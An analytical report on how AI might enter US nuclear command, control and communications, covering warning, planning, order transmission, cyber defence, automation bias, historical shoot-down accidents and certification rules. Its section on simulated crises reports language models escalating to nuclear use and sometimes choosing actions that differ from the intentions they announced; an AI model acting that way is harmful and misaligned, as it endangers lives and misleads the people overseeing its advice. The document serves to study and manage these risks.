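Outsiders cannot see which software STRATCOM's planners use, but its commanders have said publicly what they want AI to do. Their goals differ across the five functions of nuclear command, and an error would do much more damage in some functions than in others.

### What STRATCOM has said and paid for

Cotton (2024) said in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. He did not name a program or a budget. He complained that STRATCOM could not make full use of its own data sources because they came in incompatible formats and new software waited a long time for security approval. He also asked for research into the "cascading effects" of AI models and into how AI might enter nuclear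 decisions indirectly, which Shanahan also worried about a year later.

In November 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he wanted AI to speed up planning, process intelligence and track the state of his forces.

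In March 2025, Cotton used firmer language, telling the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". But he still described its adoption in nuclear systems as a gap to bridge, and he asked for data scientists. The most concrete project in his testimony was the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which monitors nuclear command networks for intruders. Congress ordered the pilot, and STRATCOM leads it. Cotton did not specify how much of it relies on AI.

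His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has emphasized AI less. Before his confirmation hearing in October 2025, he answered 11 questions about nuclear command in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. None of the questions were about AI, and he didn't mention it. In the section on electronic warfare, he mentioned "AI-ready" software that would give commanders a better picture of radio and radar signals. In August 2026 he described AI as one of the technologies changing the threats STRATCOM faces, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

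The United States has not made an "explicit policy decision" to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, Hays wrote for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in January 2026. He attributed this to prudence and ambivalence. In June, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear integration "is clearly taking a back seat". Both judgments rest on public information. The lack of a decision does not bar AI from NC3, and a tool that only advises staff might never need one.

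Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of AI into nuclear command is already under way. Their evidence includes OpenAI's agreement to let researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories use its models, and Anthropic's classified work with the government on how its models handle nuclear topics. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the command system. These partnerships show that AI companies work closely with the nuclear weapons establishment, but they are only weak evidence that AI is being integrated into warning or launch.

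### Warning

Rule-based software already filters warning data for human operators. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile paths against a cluttered background, according to Hays. Researchers are also exploring whether AI can help tell real launches from space debris or from reflected sunlight, which caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

AI could reduce false alarms, but that depends on how the software treats the different sensors. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000 on any given day, each sensor falsely reports one on 1 day in 100,000, and no sensor misses a real one. Over a million days, one sensor would report, on average, one real attack and ten false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. Two independent sensors would both report a false attack on the same day once in 10 billion days, so when both reported an attack, it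 would be real more than 99.9% of the time.

If one AI program processes the data from both sensors, its mistakes can affect both. Suppose that when it misreads one sensor, it makes the same mistake with the other a tenth of the time. It would then falsely report an attack from both sensors' data once in a million days, as often as a real attack occurs, so only about half of double alarms would be real.

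| What processes the data | How often both sensors falsely report an attack | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software for each sensor | Once in 10 billion days | Over 99.9% |
| One AI program that repeats 1 error in 10 | Once in 1 million days | 50% |
| The same program, making a tenth as many errors | Once in 10 million days | 91% |
| One AI program that repeats 1 error in 1,000 | Once in 100 million days | 99% |
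| Two unrelated AI programs, each making a tenth as many errors | Once in 1 trillion days | Over 99.9% |

A program that repeated one error in ten would need to make 10,000 times fewer errors than today's software just to match two independent sensors, so accuracy is a poor substitute for independence. In the better design, shown in the last row, each sensor has its own program, built by a different team from different data. This would preserve dual phenomenology while reducing false alarms.

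The source of a program's data also matters. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation contains what the sensors would report in a real attack. That is probably right for a program that took its data from NORAD's computers, where the simulation was running. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no missiles, as the officers did when they checked.

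If an AI program did raise a false alarm, the error would pass from the warning crew to the first conference and then, within minutes, perhaps to the president. If it instead mistook a real attack for glare, the United States could lose its silo missiles, but its submarines could still retaliate. Designers therefore have good reason to make the software require stronger evidence to confirm an attack than to reject one.

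Responsibility for such software is also split. According to the Senate committee's questions to Correll, Space Command runs the warning sensors and the system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Correll supports adding data from "non-traditional sensors", which he thinks would make warnings more accurate. Officers can compare each new source with the others as long as they still see it separately.

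### The shortage of real attacks to learn from

Some kinds of training example for nuclear warning are much easier to find than others. Warning satellites have recorded many real rocket launches, so a program can learn what one looks like. Recordings of ordinary days are even more plentiful. To be 95% confident that a program raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, testers could check that it raises none on 300,000 days of old recordings. One sensor would need more than 800 years to collect that much data, but 20 sensors could collect it in about 41 years.

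Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers must train the program on simulated ones. It then learns what the people who wrote the simulation expected, while a real enemy would try to do something else. The program might also be especially likely to mistake another simulation for a real attack, such as the one that reached the live display in 1979. Two separate programs could share this weakness if both teams used the same simulated attacks.

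Old recordings also leave out the conditions of a war, such as jammed radars, damaged satellites and conventional missiles in flight. A program could pass every test on peacetime data and still fail in a crisis. This objection applies more strongly to AI that judges whether an attack is under way than to AI that recognizes rocket plumes, because a plume looks much the same in peace and war.

### Preparations for an attack

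AI might be more useful before a launch than after one. Software that checked satellite images every day could detect mobile launchers leaving their bases, giving leaders hours or days to take a closer look, call the other government or disperse their own forces.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warned in June 2026 about using the same information for "left of launch" operations, which stop missiles before they take off by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. The article reports that the military is adding AI to the systems that predict launches and identify what to attack to prevent them. Its author, Daniel Boguslaw, fears that leaders impressed by AI-assisted strikes on Iran would be tempted to try the same against a nuclear power.

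Predictions would also often be wrong, because armed forces move their missiles for exercises. If a rival holds 20 such exercises a year and prepares for a real attack once a century, a program that mistakes 1 exercise in 20 for the real thing will raise about 100 false warnings for every true one. That might be acceptable if each warning led to another satellite photograph, but it would be disastrous if one led to a strike. The rival might see the strike as the start of a nuclear war.

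### Planning

Most strike plans are ready before a crisis. Cotton said in November 2024 that if the president asked for something new, he would rather reply with options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. Saltini and colleagues go further and expect AI to reorder targets as warning data arrives. In a less urgent example from Lin, software finds the best route for a cruise missile long before any war.

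Saving the planning hours Cotton described would matter little in a large attack on the silos, because the president would choose from existing plans. He would be more likely to want a new plan in a regional war, when he would probably have more than minutes to decide. Faster planning would then mainly help staff compare more options and check each one more carefully, but only if STRATCOM used the saved time that way.

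An error in planning could pass through the rest of the process because no later step would be designed to catch it. Imagine that the president asks for an option that would destroy a missile base but spare a nearby town, and the program uses an old population record that leaves out a new suburb. The president sees a low estimate of deaths and chooses the option. The Pentagon checks his code and the crews check theirs. Every check succeeds because the order is genuine, but none of them tests the estimate. After the staff who prepared the option, no one would be likely to notice the mistake, and the staff would have had only a few minutes to do so.

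Hays also thinks AI could help work out which forces and communication links have survived an attack. This information could reassure a president who feared losing the ability to respond. But an error that exaggerated the losses would alarm him, and could push him to use the remaining weapons early.

### Conferencing

Cotton testified about upgrades to the conference system that connects the president with his advisers. He wanted the system to be more secure and resilient and to give everyone on the call the same picture. He did not mention AI when describing the upgrades.

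Hays describes software that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an enemy's reactions and point out options that people had missed, much like a wargame in nearly real time. Data are even scarcer here than in warning. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so nobody could check a forecast that the enemy would back down 80% of the time. The president would also receive the forecast when he was least able to question it. Radar can show within minutes that a launch report is false, but nothing would show that a forecast was wrong until after he had acted on it.

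Blair reported that calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. More modest software could help by continuing to try every known number and showing the president who was missing. A mistake would be easy to notice because people on the call could ask who was there.

### Sending the order

A launch order already travels by several routes at once. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans at the Air Force command for bombers and silo missiles, told a conference in 2025 that AI should determine the "fastest and most secure pathway" for the message. He said an operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. According to TWZ, he also warned that ignoring AI would mean losing.

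Sending an order by only one route could be less reliable than sending it by all of them. If each of five routes has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, an order sent by all five is lost once in 100,000 times. A program that sent it only by a route with a 1 in 100 chance of failing would lose it 1,000 times as often. Neuman may have meant that AI should manage a larger network and still send copies by every route, which would avoid this problem. An enemy who had compromised a route could detect or block an encrypted order, but could not forge one without the codes.

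The most likely error here is therefore a missing order rather than a false one. Missing orders weaken positive control, and an enemy who learned of the weakness might doubt that the United States could retaliate. A missing order could also prolong a war. Cotton has said that the purpose of nuclear command is to know when to shoot, to know that the order is authentic and to "know when to stop". If a program misdirected the order to stop, some crews could keep fighting a nuclear war after the president had ended it.

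### Managing and maintaining the forces

Commanders need to know which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready, and Cotton wants AI to save them time. The most popular proposal is predictive maintenance, in which software studies past failures and recommends replacing parts shortly before they would break. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it for communication systems at the same conference as Neuman. The armed forces already use AI for maintenance and supply elsewhere, and breakdowns, unlike nuclear war, happen often enough for software to learn from them.

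Hays classifies maintenance as low risk, and he is probably right, because engineers usually have weeks or months to find a mistake. However, software that overestimates how long a part lasts could leave the same fault in hundreds of missiles, while a technician who misjudges a worn part affects only one. Inspecting a few randomly chosen missiles, whatever the program recommends, would catch most such errors.

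False reports about the forces could matter more in a crisis. If software wrongly listed several submarines as out of contact, the president might worry that an enemy had found them. Officers would need a way to check the list with the people who communicate with the submarines.

### Cyber defence

Scharre and Depp named cybersecurity as an area of NC3 where work on AI continues. It is a sensible place to start, partly because there are too many systems for people to watch closely. Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate that American nuclear command has more than 200. Much of the traffic on these networks is probably repetitive, as when Minuteman launch centres query each missile in turn, so a program can learn the normal pattern and alert an analyst to anything unusual.

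The Cyber Instrumentation Pilot fits this approach and is meant to work with any make of equipment, covering the system from individual sites to the whole network. Correll credited dedicated funding from Congress with "tremendous strides" in NC3 cybersecurity over two years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is developing programs that could defend military networks by themselves, according to Hays.

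The safest arrangement is for software to detect intruders and for people to decide whether to disconnect anything. If a program monitored 200 systems and wrongly flagged each one once in 1,000 days, it would raise a false alarm about every five days. An analyst could easily deal with that, but a program that could act on its own would disconnect a working system each time. It would probably make more mistakes in a crisis, when traffic is heaviest and least typical. A real launch order would be among the most unusual messages the network ever carried, although exercises could provide similar examples.

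Monitoring can also create a weakness. A tool that watches every system needs a connection to each one, so an enemy who took control of the tool could reach them all. One-way links out of each launch centre would greatly reduce this danger. They would also prevent the tool from disconnecting anything inside the centre by itself.

### How close each function is to a launch decision

STRATCOM divides nuclear command into "Detect, Decide, Direct". Errors in detecting and deciding can change what the president orders, while errors in directing mainly affect whether the order arrives. The ranking below starts with the function closest to the decision and also accounts for how long people have to catch a mistake.

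| Function | Time to catch an error | Best protection | AI in the United States, on public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conferencing | Minutes at most | Advisers who can disagree | Proposed |
| 2. Warning | Minutes | A sensor the program does not touch | Tested for missile defence |
| 3. Planning | Minutes in a crisis, months in peacetime | Staff who check the data | Decision tools in development |
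| 4. Sending the order | Minutes | Codes and several routes | Proposed |
| 5. Cyber defence | Minutes to days | Analysts who approve any disconnection | Work under way |
| 6. Force management | Days to months | Inspections | Proposed, and in use elsewhere in the military |

Conferencing ranks first because no one reviews the advice after the president hears it. Warning is a close second and arguably more dangerous in practice, since a false alarm could start the process in peacetime.

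A program's permissions can matter more than its place in the table. Hays puts tools that detect fake signals in his highest risk class if they could trigger automatic retaliation, although detecting fake signals would otherwise be ordinary cyber defence. Likewise, a warning program that can only prompt an officer to look again is safer than a maintenance program that can take missiles out of service by itself.

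On the public evidence, the AI applications closest to use are mostly in the lower half of the table. STRATCOM may be choosing them out of caution, but they are also the easiest places to use AI. Companies already sell software for maintenance and network security, there is plenty of data, and people can tell whether the software works. Lin lists commercial use, clear tests and time for human review among the marks of a lower-risk application. Caution and convenience would therefore both lead STRATCOM to start with these applications, so it is not yet clear which has kept AI out of nuclear warning. The answer will be clearer if a company offers STRATCOM a warning program that performs better than the present software in every available test.

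## What human control means when a machine supplies the advice

STRATCOM would almost certainly keep people in charge of every decision if it bought a better warning program. Officers would still judge the warning, and only the president could order a launch. But the program would choose much of what they saw. If 40 sensor reports and intelligence items come in within five minutes and the screen has room for five, the software makes part of the judgment by picking those five, without anyone breaking a rule.

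Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss. This could help a great deal, but analysts who come to rely on it will probably stop looking for connections it does not point out.

As Shanahan feared, the people at the end of the chain may not know that a program played any part in the advice. A president can discount advice he knows came from a program, but he would not know to do so if it reached him as an officer's own assessment. A human in the loop is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that the person can notice when something is wrong.

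### Automation bias, distrust and lost skill

Automation bias means trusting a program more than its accuracy warrants. Following its advice most of the time is not necessarily bias. If a program is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, an officer who cannot tell which of the program's answers are wrong does best to accept them all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The staff in the Iran war who expected Maven to flag outdated data made an error of omission.

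People can also trust a program too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite evidence that distrust grows after a failure, even if the program is normally very reliable. A warning crew that has sat through ten false alarms in a month may dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that too much or too little trust can distort a decision even when the AI works as intended.

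More accurate software does not cure over-trust and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from over-trust when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The likely reason is that frequent mistakes give people practice in catching them. An officer who checks 50 cases a day from a program that errs once in 10 will see about five errors a day and keep looking for them. If the program errs once in 10,000, the officer will see one about every 200 days.

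Officers who no longer work from raw radar data also get worse at reading it, and their successors may never learn. The program's few remaining errors are likely to be the difficult ones, so the people meant to catch them need more skill than before, even though they have less.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

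People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with moderate knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, while a lot makes them less willing. These rates include changes after both good and bad advice, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

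Kahn and colleagues came closer to that in May 2025, when they ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

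Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, and infer that whatever protects cadets from over-trust does little to reduce distrust. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were counted (236 people, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine versions of the test).

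The result on over-trust is encouraging, but the test conditions were gentle. The cadets were students earning a tiny amount of course credit, and the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. Everyone also had to form their own view and answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven often sees the program's label first. The test also could not detect errors of omission, the kind the staff made in Iran.

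Over-reliance can also come from orders, even when the operator has no bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check the Lavender program's suggestions were probably wrong, and that its use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. An officer who follows a rule set by commanders may fully understand the program's limits, and better training would not change the outcome.

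### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot accidents

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air 655 had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

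The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner and recorded it climbing steadily along a commercial air route. But one operator reported a transponder code that suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter, probably after picking up a different aircraft on the ground at the airport. Crew members then called out that the plane was descending toward the ship. The large displays did not show whether a plane was climbing, so checking this meant comparing altitude figures taken a few seconds apart. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which seemed to confirm what the crew already believed.

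Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. This oversimplifies a little, because Aegis gave the crew figures to interpret, and they misread those figures more than they distrusted them.

In the Patriot accidents, the crews trusted the machine's incorrect classifications. In March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet's friend-or-foe transponder did not respond. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognizing threats, not on spotting false alarms. The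 ministry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the battery's crew had waited.

In April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in the automated system started the cascade, and the Army's established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to it.

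An order to trust machines more might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Tornado, and an order to trust them less would have had the reverse effect. In both cases the crew settled early on one interpretation and had almost no information that could contradict it.

A nuclear warning would put people under similar pressure. A president with six minutes to decide would have only a little longer than the captain of the *Vincennes* had, and he would hear an interpretation that others had already settled on. If a conventional war were under way, he and his officers would also be expecting an attack. The display is the easiest problem to fix. A screen should show the fact that best separates a real attack from a false alarm, such as whether the radars have detected anything, so that nobody has to work it out under stress.

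The crews' reason for hurrying applies less well to a president. Both crews thought they might die if they waited, and they would have been right if the threat had been real. A president with submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983, was also in a better position than the crews to doubt his computer, because his job was to report an attack, not to fire.

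### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers can check whether a machine is right that an aircraft is an enemy, but they can't check its advice on how to respond to a nuclear threat against a right answer. They have instead studied what language models do when they play the leaders themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interact for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested showed some escalation, even when the game began without a conflict, and some runs escalated suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare for most models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and in the game that began peacefully, nuclear attacks made up about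 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions. The exception was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts responded similarly overall, but their individual actions differed considerably. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the team members agreed with one another far too much, which is a weakness in an adviser.

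Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer though no longer the latest. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

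In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
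|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Two, both through simulated accidents |

Time pressure seems to have changed how GPT-5.2 played. In games with no deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it played in the others.

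The high rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence of what a model would advise a real president. The states were fictional, the models were playing to win, and some instructions encouraged them to act, for example with a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. No people played the same games, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under those rules.

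In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues replaced the game with multiple-choice questions about real countries. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half on nuclear escalation, and put every version to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, all the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

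The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would not see this variation. Asking repeatedly and reporting the spread of answers would help, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

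The wording of the question also affected the answers. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points in one model and by about 4 in each of two others. The country being advised made a larger difference. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also had no human answers for comparison, and a model could suggest talks or ask for more information only if an option allowed it.

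Users can also steer a model away from escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Instructing the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the setting that controls how random the model's answers are cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

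One small model is not enough to support that conclusion. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's unhurried games show that restraint can be bad advice too. Their result also raises a problem for human control, because if 50 words of standing instructions can halve a model's aggression, whoever writes them influences the advice a president receives. That person may be a contractor unknown to anyone in the chain of command.

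None of these simulations had a person review the model's advice before an order was given. They are good evidence that the advice depends on the model's instructions, its deadline and chance, but they cannot show how much of that variation would remain after a commander's staff discussed the advice. The experiments on aircraft recognition tested people, but not on strategic decisions. A better test would give serving officers a model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis, sometimes with a deliberate flaw, and count how often they noticed the flaw.

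### Remedies and how well they would work

Saltini and Pan would judge a command system by its results rather than by whether a human is in the loop. They suggest that nuclear powers agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million per year. They borrow the method from American regulators of nuclear power plants, who in 1986 set a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such a risk by multiplying the chances that each successive safeguard fails.

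Suppose a program invents a threat once in ten years, automatic checks miss 1 such error in 1,000, officers miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and a president who hears the warning orders a launch 1 time in 10. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10 million. But if the officers have learned to trust the program and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk is 50 times higher, even though humans still review the warning and decide whether to launch. Saltini and Pan concede that the method doesn't handle human and organizational factors well, so nobody could confidently supply the figure for the officers. The limit is more useful for finding a system's weak point than for certifying that the system is safe.

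A program could report how sure it is that an attack is under way. The West Point results offer some support for this, since the cadets took account of how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. But the comparison group did not, and Horowitz and Kahn found that such information also mattered little to people with below-average trust in AI. A percentage is only useful if someone can check it. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when they say 70%, but no one can do this for nuclear attacks. The program could instead list missing evidence, such as "no radar report yet", which officers can understand without trusting its calculations.

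A second team working without AI is probably the best protection for nuclear warning. If a team using the program accepts a false warning 1 time in 10 and an unaided team does so 1 time in 5, both will accept it only 1 time in 50, provided their mistakes are independent. To keep them independent, the unaided team must work from the sensor data and not see the program's conclusion first. A second team would also preserve the skills that relying on the program erodes.

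The drawback is that at least one of two teams is more likely to miss an attack than a single team would be. If each overlooks a real attack 1 time in 20, at least one will do so about 1 time in 10, and leaders need a rule for when the teams disagree. Waiting is a sensible rule for a country with submarines at sea. Two teams also need more staff, and the Army has been using Maven to save staff. A version that needs fewer people would have each officer write down a judgment before seeing the program's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people verify an output themselves, while some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust.

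Recording objections takes little effort and would help investigators afterwards, but it would not necessarily help anyone make the decision. An analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab apparently never reached the planners. To influence the decision, an objection has to reach the person who decides, together with the assessment it concerns. It should also be rare enough to attract attention, because leaders will soon ignore a standard disclaimer.

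Shanahan proposes a related rule, that national security leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. It would have the same weakness if officials applied it to everything. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that even a word processor's auto-complete feature is a use of AI. Disclosures would be more useful if analysts stated which conclusions rested on a model's output and whether a person had checked them against the original data.

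A fixed minimum deliberation time, before which nobody may act, would probably have saved the Tornado. A three-minute minimum would fit within the roughly six minutes a president may have in an attack on American silos, but it would use up most of the four minutes available against a missile from a nearby submarine.

Time alone is not enough for human control. More minutes would have helped the *Vincennes* only if somebody had used them to compare the altitude figures. A rule that requires a specific event before a decision, instead of a minimum number of minutes, would be harder to satisfy just by waiting. The rule that radar must confirm a satellite warning already works this way.

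## Why nuclear forces have been kept slow

The rule that radar must confirm a satellite warning is one of many that make nuclear forces slower than they could be. Analysts who expect militaries to keep AI out of nuclear launches point out that such rules have stayed in place for decades as computers got faster, and that most of the reasons for them have little to do with technology.

### The reasons for caution

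The most important reason is that nobody can undo a launch. As far as outsiders know, nobody can recall an American nuclear missile or destroy it in flight. An officer who proposes a faster procedure therefore has to show that it adds almost no chance of a launch nobody ordered, however much time it saves.

Leaders also want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves, and a ruler who fears a coup has a particular reason not to share it with any person or machine. Experts at a February 2025 workshop disagreed about how leaders would see AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Some expected older leaders to distrust it, while others said leaders often accept AI more readily than their subordinates do.

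Presidents have seldom rehearsed the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief reported, when Congress was writing the defence law for fiscal 2022, that every past president since Nixon except Carter had declined to take part in strategic nuclear exercises. A president who has never practised will rely heavily on what officers, and any software they use, present to him. Reserving the launch decision for the president is therefore a good barrier to automated launch, but it does little to limit the influence of automated advice.

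Officers have personal reasons to be careful. In 2007 a bomber crew flew six nuclear cruise missiles across the United States without knowing they were on board. The next year Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's top general and its civilian head, partly because of that mistake. An officer can expect blame for adopting a new program that fails, but rarely takes a risk by keeping an old one that works. Fear of blame can also lead officers to hide problems, and those who hide their own mistakes might hide a program's too. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, in a unit where anything short of a perfect score could hurt a career.

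Procurement slows the military's adoption of AI, regardless of what people think of the technology. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, said in the institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) that AI is advancing faster than the Pentagon's procurement process can handle.

### How a component earns nuclear certification

The Air Force has written much of this caution into its rules for nuclear certification. If it wants new software for the console from which a crew launches missiles, for example, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) requires the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center to draw up a plan that lists what must be shown about the software.

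The design must then go through four steps. Engineers check that it is compatible with the weapon. The Air Force Safety Center, independent of the program, decides whether it is safe. A group of specialists drafts operating rules, which an under secretary of defense must approve, and the Air Force publishes the technical manuals. After that, the command that will use the software trains a unit, screens its people for reliability and inspects it. The Nuclear Weapons Center's commander signs a summary letter once every step is complete. Crews may use only certified items in nuclear operations.

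The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, last amended in 2022) sets out the detailed requirements. They centre on "critical signals", the messages that unlock, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Each signal that readies a weapon must start with the action of an authorized person. A launch needs two separate human actions that nobody could perform by accident, but one action is enough to cancel it. If the software detects a fault that it cannot fix, it must return to a safe state and stop.

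The Air Force also tells designers to avoid a system that automatically begins arming a weapon unless the operator intervenes. That is a human-on-the-loop design, which the military may accept for missile defence but the manual discourages for nuclear weapons.

Stray radiation or a hardware fault can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. If the command for "safe" were 000 and the command for "arm" were 011, two flipped bits would turn one into the other. The Air Force therefore requires commands to differ by enough bits to prevent this.

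For the strictest reviews, the testers must be independent of the developers in management, money and technical work. They write their own tests for sabotage and keep their findings from the developers. The developers must buy their compilers without letting the seller learn what they will be used for.

### Why learning software fits badly

A program that learns from examples, such as the neural networks behind most modern AI, could meet some of these rules. Two of them are that the software must not change its own instructions and that the copy in the field must match the certified copy, if necessary bit for bit. A neural network can satisfy both if its developers stop training it before testing and never let it learn while in use.

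The rule that testers must be able to understand and easily audit the source code is harder to satisfy. The code that runs a neural network may be short and clear, but the network's behaviour comes from its internal settings. The Air Force counts parameters and data files as software if they affect how the weapon system operates, so the settings would fall under the manual. A reviewer reading one setting per second, eight hours a day, would need 347 working days to read the 10 million settings of a fairly small network, and would still understand little about the network.

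Testing cannot fully make up for this. Flash memory often moves data around to avoid wearing out. In the manual, the Air Force forbids this where it could affect critical signals, unless testers have tried every possible combination of addresses. Testers could not try every input to a network that reads pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, because the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits.

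Retraining makes the problem worse, because the Air Force allows lighter testing of updates only if developers leave the nuclear code unchanged, and retraining can change nearly every setting. If full verification took a year and a company released a better model every two months, the certified model would be six releases old when it entered service. This process could hardly meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models.

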